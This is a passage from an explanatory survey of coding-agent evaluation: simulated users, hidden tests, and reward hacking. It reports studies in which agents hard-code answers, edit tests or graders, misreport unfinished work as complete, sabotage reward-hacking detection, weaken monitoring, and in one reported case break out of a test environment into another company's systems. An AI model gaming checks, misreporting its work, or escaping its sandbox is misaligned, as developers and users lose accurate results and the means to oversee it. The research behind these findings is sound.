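Eleven of the assistants also received every requirement at once, with no user to talk to. They passed 60.3% of the tests on average. Talking to the architect raised this to 75.9%, but talking to any other simulated user lowered it.

The simulator gives the architect a tool for running the hidden tests, which few real users have. The architect's role is to check the work thoroughly and give the assistant concrete evidence. Some of the improvement over complete instructions probably comes from this access to the tests. Deng and colleagues caution that their results don't separate the effects of expertise, information and feedback.

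### How often real users change their requirements

All these benchmarks need a record of real behaviour to imitate, and many use *SWE-chat* (2026), a growing collection of coding sessions. By September 2026 it contained more than 229,000 user prompts from over 700 public repositories. Its users are open-source developers who chose to log their work, so it provides little evidence about programmers working on private company code.

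*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from SWE-chat that users correct or interrupt the assistant's output 44% of the time. A user who does this may only be pointing out a bug, so the figure doesn't show how often users change their goals.

Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They sorted 2,292 sessions from SWE-chat by what happened to the user's goal:

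- **Stable:** The goal is fairly clear from the start, and later messages mostly add context or point out mistakes.
- **Evolving:** The first request is incomplete, and later messages add limits, missing cases or other details.
- **Pivoting:** The user changes the goal, priorities or technical approach partway through.

They report only how common each pattern was in each group of users relative to the average, but the averages can be worked out from this. Among non-coders, pivoting was 0.86 times as common as average, evolving 0.06 times and stable 3.48 times. The three shares must add up to 1 within the group, so if *p*, *e* and *s* are the average shares of pivoting, evolving and stable goals,

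$$0.86p + 0.06e + 3.48s = 1$$

The other three groups give similar equations, and the values that fit all four closely imply that about 25% of the sessions had a stable goal (*s*), 66% gained requirements along the way (*e*) and 9% changed direction (*p*).

The two-thirds figure could support any of the three positions on hidden tests, because the records don't show whether a user who added a requirement had wanted it from the start.

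The same figures show that SWE-Journey's simulated non-coder differs from real ones. About 88% of the real non-coders' sessions had stable goals, although there were only 27 such sessions. Deng and colleagues made their simulated non-coder change direction anyway, because otherwise it would have been too similar to the product manager. They say their four simulated users aren't meant to match how often real people behave in each way. The low score with the non-coder therefore comes from a user who is more difficult than the non-coders in the records.

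### Replaying recorded sessions

A simulated user can also imitate one particular person. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions. A new assistant starts from the original request. After each of its turns, the simulated user stays silent by default and sends a message only when the new session reaches a situation like the one in which the real user spoke.

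The best of seven assistants, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 63% of runs and needed an average of 1.38 corrections, with gentle hints counting as a fifth of a correction. The weakest, MiniMax-2.7, succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17. When four people compared real and simulated sessions, they mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, which isn't significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing.

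This is a good result, but the simulated user's prompt contains the real user's later messages word for word, as Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) point out in *SWE-WhatIf*. The selection of sessions also favours the hidden-test model, since Wu and colleagues kept only those with clear goals and checkable results. Fewer than 1% of the sessions became tasks.

Kim and colleagues replace the list of messages with a model of what the user wanted. For each wish, it records what would satisfy the user and, where relevant, what led them to raise or drop it. In one session, the user wanted a command to print its help text in certain cases. A review of the change then suggested adding a line to explain why the help appears, and the user asked for that too, provided the change was small. In one replay with a new assistant, the assistant's review didn't suggest the line, so the simulated user never asked for it.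 In another replay, the review made a similar suggestion, and the simulated user did ask.

A hidden test for the extra line would be right in the second replay but wrong in the first. A defender of the hidden-test model could answer that the user would have preferred the line in both cases but hadn't thought of it. The recording can't settle this, because it shows only what happened after one review.

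Kim and colleagues identified 491 wishes across 89 sessions. Of these, 291 had a condition for when the user would raise them, and only 6 had one for when the user would drop them. Most of the conditions (137 of 230) required only that the assistant finish something else first. Someone who asks for tests once a feature works may have planned both from the start. The other 93 depended on an event in the session or something the user learned, which fits the view that people settle their goals as they work.

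The number of dropped wishes understates how often people changed their minds, because when a user revised a request without learning anything new, the method recorded only the final version.

### Comparing the simulators

Kim and colleagues compared their simulated user with three others on the same 89 sessions. The first used SWE-Together's method. The second used SWE-Interact's fixed stages, with the recorded user's wishes in place of benchmark requirements. The third received the same wishes and a plain instruction to act as the user.

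First, each simulator wrote the user's next message at every point in the recordings, and a language model rated how similar it was to the real one. The researchers then replayed each session with two versions of an assistant, one that repeated actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. With a good simulator, the second version should score higher because it gives the user less to complain about. A win rate of 50% would mean the simulator didn't distinguish between the two.

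| Simulator | Similarity to real reply (0–100) | Win rate of the better assistant | Replays with a premature request | Replays where it wrongly let something pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 66.3% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 55.6% | 12.9% | 96.1% |
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 50.6% | 53.4% | 3.4% |
| Plain instruction | 26.3 | 55.1% | 77.5% | 1.7% |

Only SWE-WhatIf's win rate was significantly above 50%. SWE-Together's simulated user was almost as good at reproducing real replies, but when the assistant did something new, the simulated user had no suitable message and usually told it to carry on. SWE-Interact's simulated user often asked for things before the real user had. It may do better in its original form, because Kim and colleagues removed its ability to inspect files to make the comparison fair.

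Even the best simulator does not closely match the real user. A similarity of 53.2 corresponds to an average rating of about 3.1 out of 5. In 52% of replays, SWE-WhatIf's simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested. When 16 people read replays of their own sessions, they marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Some found their simulated versions too formal, and three said the simulated user kept insisting on a point they would have let go.

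### Does a more realistic user train a better assistant?

Training with an unrealistic simulated user could still produce a good assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested this by training copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. Some simulated users were chat models instructed to play a person, and another was a model trained on what people had written to ChatGPT. Language models given the user's goal scored each conversation, and the score was the reward.

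In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user to the untrained one 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57% of the time. Using a larger model for the simulated user made the realistic version more useful for training, but not the role-playing one.

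Programming may be an exception. On a benchmark of real requests, training with the realistic user improved results in most categories, especially creative writing, but made no significant difference for coding or maths. The researchers suggest that these tasks usually have a right answer, so the assistant's ability matters more than how it handles the conversation. If so, a crude simulator may be enough for training coding assistants. But this reasoning applies best to requests that contain enough information to determine the answer, and the hidden-test model is meant to help with requests that don't.

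Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulated users that also judge the assistant. Before each message, the simulated user writes a private thought about the assistant's last reply and rates it from 1 to 5. This can capture dissatisfaction that a user never expresses. Assistants trained with these ratings as the reward were about as good as those trained with separate judges, with less than half the computation. The ratings also agreed with human judgements more closely than ratings from role-playing models of the same size.

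The researchers told the model to consider only what a user could observe, so its rating, unlike hidden tests, can't penalise a fault that the user wouldn't notice.

### What an assistant loses if goals aren't fixed

Kim and colleagues roughly show how much a benchmark misses if it treats every goal as fixed. They ranked five assistants on 58 replayed tasks. On the 35 tasks where no wish depended on a situation that arose during the work, GPT-6 Sol came first and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fourth. On the 23 tasks with at least one such wish, the two swapped places. The groups are small, with one replay per task, so the exact order is uncertain. But a developer who tested only on fixed goals could well choose the wrong assistant for users whose requests depend on what they see during the work.

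The loss could be greater for wishes that nobody has recorded. Kim and colleagues' simulated user asks only for what the real user asked for, even if a new assistant's work would have led that person to want something else. Such a replay can't show how an assistant would handle a goal that its own work helped to form.

If tests are only evidence of the programmer's goal, the main problem with simulated users is that they are too reliable. Asking a question is less useful when the answer may be wrong, so an assistant that practises on perfect answers will ask too often and trust the replies too much. Models trained on real conversations could help correct this. UserLM-8b estimates how likely a person with a given goal is to write a given message, which is the probability needed to infer the goal from the message using Bayes' rule.

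Defenders of the hidden-test model can reply that a crude simulated user still teaches useful habits. An assistant can learn that guessing is risky from a user who leaves something out and answers when asked, and it hardly matters whether that user sounds like a person. ColBench supports this, since training with a simple simulated user greatly improved results. But ColBench used the same kind of simulated user for training and evaluation, so it doesn't show that the habit carries over to other users.

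In the experiment with 283 people, a simulated user mostly failed to stand in for real ones. The assistant trained on role-play earned higher rewards from its own simulated user, yet people liked it no better than the untrained one. Testing assistants with other simulated users gave a warning of this failure. Assistants trained on role-play did much worse with the realistic simulated user, while the assistant trained with the realistic user also did well with the role-playing ones. A developer who can't afford a study with real programmers can at least test a coding assistant with a simulated user that wasn't used to train it.

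## What happens when agents optimise against tests?

A test suite, like a simulated user, can become a poor measure of an assistant that trained on it. The suite may be accurate for programs that somebody wrote to do a task, but much less accurate for programs that a search selected because they pass.

Suppose an agent attempts a hard task. Each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests, and a 94% chance of failing. The tests therefore reject about 95% of wrong programs. A developer who lets the agent try up to 50 times gets a passing program with probability

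$$1 - 0.94^{50} \approx 0.95$$

Five out of six programs that pass the suite are wrong. The same suite would work well on an easier task that the agent usually gets right.

Trying again makes a wrong program much more likely to reach the developer, although the five-in-six ratio stays the same. With one attempt at the hard task, the developer usually gets nothing and accepts a wrong program 5% of the time. With 50 attempts, that 5% rises to about 80%.

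Hiding the tests makes no difference here, because somebody can keep testing programs until one passes without the agent ever reading the tests. Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because it makes the kinds of attempts it rewards more common, and on this task five-sixths of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

A second suite helps if the developer runs it only once, on the program that the first suite selected. If it also rejects 95% of wrong programs, and the two suites miss different faults, the share of wrong programs among those that pass falls from five in six after the first suite to one in five after both. But if the developer has the agent try again after each failure, the agent is then searching for a program that passes both suites.

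### Overfitting in automated program repair

Researchers met this problem before language models wrote much code. An automated repair system takes a program that fails a test and searches for a change that makes every test pass. GenProg, an early system, made random edits and kept the most successful versions. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) recall in *EvilGenie* that GenProg, when it had to sort a list, once returned an empty one. This passed because the checker tested only whether the output was in order, which an empty list always is.

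Two papers from 2015 showed that such results were common. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches that GenProg had produced for 105 bugs in large C programs. Its developers had reported fixes for 55 of the bugs, but only 2 had a correct patch, and most of the other patches amounted to deleting part of the program's functionality. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues gave repair systems one test suite and evaluated their patches on another. They often failed the second suite, and some broke behaviour that had worked before the repair.

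GenProg edited programs at random and had no idea what the tests were for. Its overfitting came entirely from selecting whatever passed.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in agents that build whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. The reference programs for these two tasks have about 1,500 and 110,000 lines.

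The agent receives a specification, some starter code and a visible suite averaging 59 tests. Each visible test covers one feature. The hidden suite, averaging 93 tests, combines the features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The reference program passes both suites, so every task is possible.

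Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap depends mostly on the hidden ones. The gap tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

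Stronger models, as measured by MMLU scores, had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. MMLU is a general knowledge exam and only a rough guide to programming ability.

Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often widened. An earlier study by the same team found a clearer trend when agents tried to speed up code for graphics chips. The success rate on isolated speed tests was 26.4 percentage points higher than in realistic use after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100 steps.

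In one run on the C compiler task, the agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that recognised the visible test cases and returned stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search ranked programs by their visible score, so it kept the second program.

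A developer might try to narrow the gap by making the visible suite more thorough. In the study, adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed it on several other tasks.

### How much of the gap is hacking?

SpecBench treats the visible pass rate as the proxy and the hidden pass rate as the true objective. It therefore assumes that a program that passes every hidden test has done what the user wanted, and it counts any gap between the two rates as hacking. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden suite is finite and can't prove that a program meets the whole specification. A small gap can also be misleading. Some of the C compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work and failed both suites.

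Even without any optimisation, a program can score lower on tests that combine features than on tests of one feature, because the combined tests are harder. Suppose a programmer who has never seen the tests writes a program in which each feature works 90% of the time. The program would pass about 90% of tests that use one feature but only 0.9³, or 73%, of tests that need three, a gap of 17 points.

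The researchers' inspection suggests that much of the gap has this kind of cause. They rarely found deliberate exploits. More often, features that worked separately failed together, or the program mishandled unusual cases. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features didn't share information. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not deliberately hacking, yet their measure counts the 65-point gap as reward hacking. Such cases would be better described as test overfitting, though some are simply incompetence.

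The smaller gaps of stronger models also fit this explanation, since a weak model may be unable to build the parts that connect the features. But inability can't explain everything, because on the database task where extra tests cut the gap by 26 points, the agent could evidently do much of the missing work once a visible test required it.

Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using SpecBench. Its developers had relied on a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, which checked only that valid programs ran correctly. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs, which it compiled instead of reporting an error.

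A programmer who relies on the compiler to catch mistakes would quickly notice this fault, but someone who compiles only finished, working code might never see it. The C standard defines which programs are invalid, but few user requests come with a specification that detailed.

### EvilGenie

Gabor and colleagues measured more directly what a hidden failure means. They gave agents 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and, without telling them, held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten tests. The agents could read and edit the remaining tests and the script that runs them. People then reviewed the programs flagged by the hidden tests, a check for edited files or a language model.

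Of the 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, seven were classified as reward hacks. Three others used a partial method that worked on the visible cases. The remaining four were honest mistakes; three ran too slowly and one missed an unusual case. In this experiment, failing a hidden test was therefore a good warning of hacking, but not proof of it.

The hidden tests also missed faults in three programs that Claude Code wrote. These programs used partial methods that passed both suites but would fail on other inputs. They are false accepts like those in the SWE-bench audits, except that here the agent had visible tests to work against.

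Nine of the 154 problems were faulty because their tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The table shows how much this mattered.

| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Partial method, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 faulty problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

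There were only nine faulty problems, so 44.4% means four programs. Still, all three agents seldom hard-coded answers when an honest solution could pass the tests, and hard-coded them much more often when the tests conflicted with the request.

Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found no clear overall change in hacking over time, although the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models may still hack on harder problems.

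### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created this conflict on purpose. A language model altered the tests for SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench tasks, either by changing one expected output to contradict the description or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. The agent could see the tests and had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if it found a flaw. It could therefore pass only by ignoring its instructions.

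GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered output and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered output. Agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognised particular test cases, interfered with how the tests compared results, or made a function give different answers to the same input. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

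On the SWE-bench tasks, more capable models generally cheated more, whereas SpecBench's gap was smaller for stronger models. Both can be true because a stronger model is better at making a database's features work together, which lowers its SpecBench gap, and also better at finding a way past an impossible test. But the newer Claude models in the experiment cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so greater ability doesn't necessarily lead to more cheating.

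The wording of the instructions made a large difference on contest problems. When the tests were contradictory, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the problems under a loose prompt and on 1% under the prompt that told it to stop and explain the flaw. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

Gabor and colleagues object that correcting a wrong test is arguably good behaviour, even when the instructions forbid it. The objection is reasonable when an agent repairs the test and tells the user. It doesn't apply when an agent writes code that detects a wrong test and returns the wrong answer only for that case.

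In ImpossibleBench, the written description represents the user's intent, and the visible tests are fallible evidence of it. An agent that treated those tests as the goal would do what GPT-5 did. Defenders of the hidden-test model can reply that the user's real hidden tests would expect the original output and reject the altered one. But the agent would then have to use the description to decide which visible tests to believe, just as someone who treats tests as evidence would.

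### Shortcuts that hidden tests don't prevent

An agent can also pass tests it has never seen by finding the accepted fix. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed a model's attempts at repository tasks for suspect behaviour. On average, the model solved 60.0% of the tasks.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
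| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing a patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving part of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it. This may be why only the two behaviours that involve finding an existing solution were associated with above-average success. But the comparison is rough because agents may take shortcuts mainly on tasks they find difficult.

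The team then added a monitor to training that checked each attempt's commands, file changes and internet use. The agent lost reward if these matched a known shortcut. A reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts as training continued, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The next table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the other two.

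| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model scored 7.7 points lower on the hidden tests but solved 50% more tasks without a flagged shortcut. The team would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on the tests alone.

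The monitor that counted the shortcuts had also penalised them in training, which is the main weakness of this result. The model may partly have learned shortcuts that the monitor couldn't recognise, and those would appear in the table as clean passes.

Reward hacking can sometimes give users what they want. Someone with a bug in an open-source project might be glad if the agent found a published fix. Using one counts as hacking here because the team wanted to train a model to fix bugs itself. But altering the tests can leave the bug in place and remove the user's means of noticing it.

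### How often current agents cheat

Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The table includes the rates that *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports for further models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
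|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain, as the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than passing tests dishonestly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file another team was still using. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

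Scenarios like these give an agent a reason to cheat, which everyday work may not. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used language models to judge 8,600 real transcripts from SWE-chat and the researchers' own coding agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, for instance by declaring unfinished work complete, and seriously weakened a monitoring or review process without permission in 1.9%. Both figures suggest that severe misconduct is uncommon in ordinary use, though neither is a rate of reward hacking.

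### Is it enough to hide the tests?

When Zhong and colleagues hid the altered tests, cheating fell almost to zero. This is unsurprising, because an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original tasks. Read-only access restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still write code for particular test cases.

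An agent that can't see its grader may still have beliefs about it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents already had a correct answer they could have submitted, but they wrongly believed the scorer would inspect how they had obtained it, so they continued the intrusion for days.

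In an assistance game, the assistant should work out what the hidden tests check, because those tests are the user's goal. In training, however, the tests belong to a developer, and the agent uses the same skill to learn the developer's habits. If training suites almost never check whether a function like `dedupe` alters the original list, an agent that predicts the tests well will learn that it can ignore this. GPT-5.2 did something similar when it recalled the `edit_only` parameter that Django's tests required.

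Hidden tests are hardest to game when an agent's code is run against them only once, at the end, and nobody uses the result to choose the agent's next attempt. This is practical for grading but impossible when the tests supply a training reward, because the purpose of a reward is to change what the agent does next.

### Letting agents report a faulty test

An agent facing an impossible test might cheat less if it could stop and ask for a person to look at the task. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

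Gomez tested a similar idea on eight newer models, using EvilGenie's nine faulty problems. Some agents had a tool for reporting suspected faults, some had a written policy against changing tests or hard-coding answers, and some had both. Every model attempted every problem five times in each setting.

| Added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against hacking | 16.9% |
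| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both additions, six of the eight models never hacked, and two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. The share of problems solved hardly changed, at 50.6% with neither addition and 52.5% with both. Agents filed 154 reports, 153 of which correctly identified the fault.

The agents often seemed to notice problems with the tests without reporting them. Their reasoning or code comments raised a concern in 44% of all runs, but their submitted answers mentioned one in only 12%. A pass-or-fail reward gives agents no more reason to mention such a concern than to state their assumptions.

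Nine contest problems are too few to show that a reporting tool would work as well on large projects. Gomez included only models that hacked in at least 8% of runs without help, so 23.6% overstates how often models in general hack. The agents' instructions also included the advice that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the advice.

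In 70 of the 193 hacked runs across the four main settings, the agent changed a test file but still submitted a correct program. Gomez counts these runs as hacking because of the change to the test file. A user who cared only about the finished code might have been satisfied, but one who planned to reuse the tests would not have been.

When an agent reports a faulty test, it is doing much the same thing as asking a clarifying question, because it is asking a person to choose between the tests and the request. Such a report makes sense only in a system where the tests can be wrong, since an agent whose goal was by definition to pass the visible tests would have no fault to report.

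### Wider effects of training on hackable tests

Reward hacking in training may also affect behaviour unrelated to tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to hack coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks vulnerable to those hacks. As the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

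When the training prompt told the model that hacking was acceptable in this setting, the model still hacked, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A model can therefore learn different things from writing the same program and passing the same tests, depending on whether it went against what the person asked for, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't record whether it did.

The researchers chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable and gave the model information about the hacks, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Other work supports the general finding. Gomez cites an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which hacking carried over to unrelated settings. Faisal reports that Anthropic research from August 2026 again found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

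Cheating can also spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

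Rejecting the cheat offered limited protection, as 34% of the agents that saw an AI reviewer's rejection in the record still cheated. A developer who runs many agents on one project may therefore need to both catch cheats and remove them from the shared record.

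## What do programmers want that behavioural tests do not check?

This version of `dedupe` keeps the original order, handles lists of lists and leaves the user's list unchanged:

```python
def dedupe(values):
    kept = []
    for value in values:
        if value not in kept:
            kept.append(value)
    return kept
```

It would pass a test for each of those wishes, but it compares every new value with the values it has already kept, so a list of 100,000 different values takes about 5 billion comparisons. A version that uses hashing needs about 100,000 lookups. The agent may also have edited three unrelated files, which the function's output wouldn't show.

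A program can therefore disappoint its user even if the tests are accurate and nobody games them. Better tests could capture some of the user's unchecked wishes more fully than others.

| What the user wants | Example with `dedupe` | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities that tests can measure but seldom do | It finishes quickly on a long list | A timed test, or a simulated attack for security |
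| Qualities of the code itself | A colleague can read and change it | A style checker or a reviewer |
| Limits on how the work is done | The agent leaves other files alone | A record of what the agent changed and ran |
| The purpose behind the request | Nobody on a mailing list gets the same email twice | Using the program for that purpose |

### What maintainers reject in patches that pass

The most direct evidence comes from METR's study of project maintainers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. They worked on GitHub as usual, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

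They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. Reviewers this strict will reject some good patches by agents too, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, gets a corrected score of 50%.

After this correction, the agents' scores from maintainers were 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores on the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that a little under 60% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged a little over 20% of all attempts, or about a third after the correction.

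The correction is rough. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% figure too high and the agents' corrected scores too low. If maintainers turn down a third of the work their own projects accepted, even a hidden test suite that perfectly captured one reviewer's standards would often fail to match another's.

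Some rejected patches didn't solve the issue or broke other code. Better tests could have caught these, so they are ordinary false accepts. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards, which no test of the program's output would reveal. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

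METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found a much smaller gap. It turned recorded coding sessions into 242 tasks from public projects and 56 from one company's private code. A language model scored each patch three times, giving 0 to 2 points each for clarity, design and fit with the project, where 1 means good enough to merge. A patch passed this review if its median total was at least 3 out of 6 and no quality scored 0 more than once. The review rejected 2.1% of the patches that passed the tests on public projects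 and 12.6% of those that passed on the company's code.

The agents were better than METR's, but the standard was also easier to meet. The researchers discarded any task whose original human patch failed the quality check, so every remaining human patch had passed. Engineers at the company approved at least 97% of the criteria for each quality, but they didn't review the model's scores for agents' patches. Both studies find that some working code falls short of a project's standards, but they leave the size of the gap uncertain.

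### A library that the tests never used

Agents can also fail to deliver something the user explicitly requested. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two agents at Microsoft to rebuild an interactive data table in Angular instead of React (both are frameworks for web interfaces). They requested a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks" that other programmers could put into their own applications.

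A library has no visible behaviour until an application uses it. The 222 tests therefore operated a demonstration page in a browser and compared its behaviour with the original's. Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions:

- **No access:** The agent couldn't run the tests and had to decide for itself when it had finished.
- **Access with a warning:** The agent could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but couldn't read their code. Its instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".
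- **Access without the warning:** The agent had the same tests, but the researchers removed the warning and some of the advice on how to work.

The researchers then read the code for four parts of the table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. They checked whether the demonstration page used the library for each part. In some runs the library contained the part but the page used its own copy, and in others the library didn't contain the part.

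To confirm these findings, they disabled the library's code for a part and reran that part's tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library had contributed nothing to that result. In a Claude run with the same total score, 12 of the 29 failed.

| Agent | Access to tests | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Library parts unused or missing (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
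| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. The other 11 runs with access scored at least 221, but in seven of them at least one part of the library was unused or missing. One agent reported that it had built the table, including sorting and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed, but it had put everything into a single 1,758-line file with no library.

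The runs without access produced real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents in those runs wrote small tests but never tried the table in a browser. Claude's libraries included 10 or 11 files of these tests and the file needed to publish the library. None of Claude's six runs with access included such tests or the publishing file, even when the library worked.

Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests are sound and a genuine library can pass all 222. The agents built genuine libraries whenever the tests were hidden, which gives the hidden-test model some support. But a reward based on the 222 tests would still be higher for a complete demonstration page than for an incomplete library, so training could teach the same habit even if the agent never saw the tests.

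The defender could also add a test that uses the library in a second application. The researchers did something similar to score the runs without access, and had to write six small applications by hand because each agent had organised its library differently. Reuse can therefore be tested, as long as someone writes a new test for each design or fixes the library's interface in advance.

The experiment had 18 runs, two agents and one task, which is enough to show that agents can do this but not to estimate how often they do. Claude avoided the problem in every run that included the warning.

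### Security and speed

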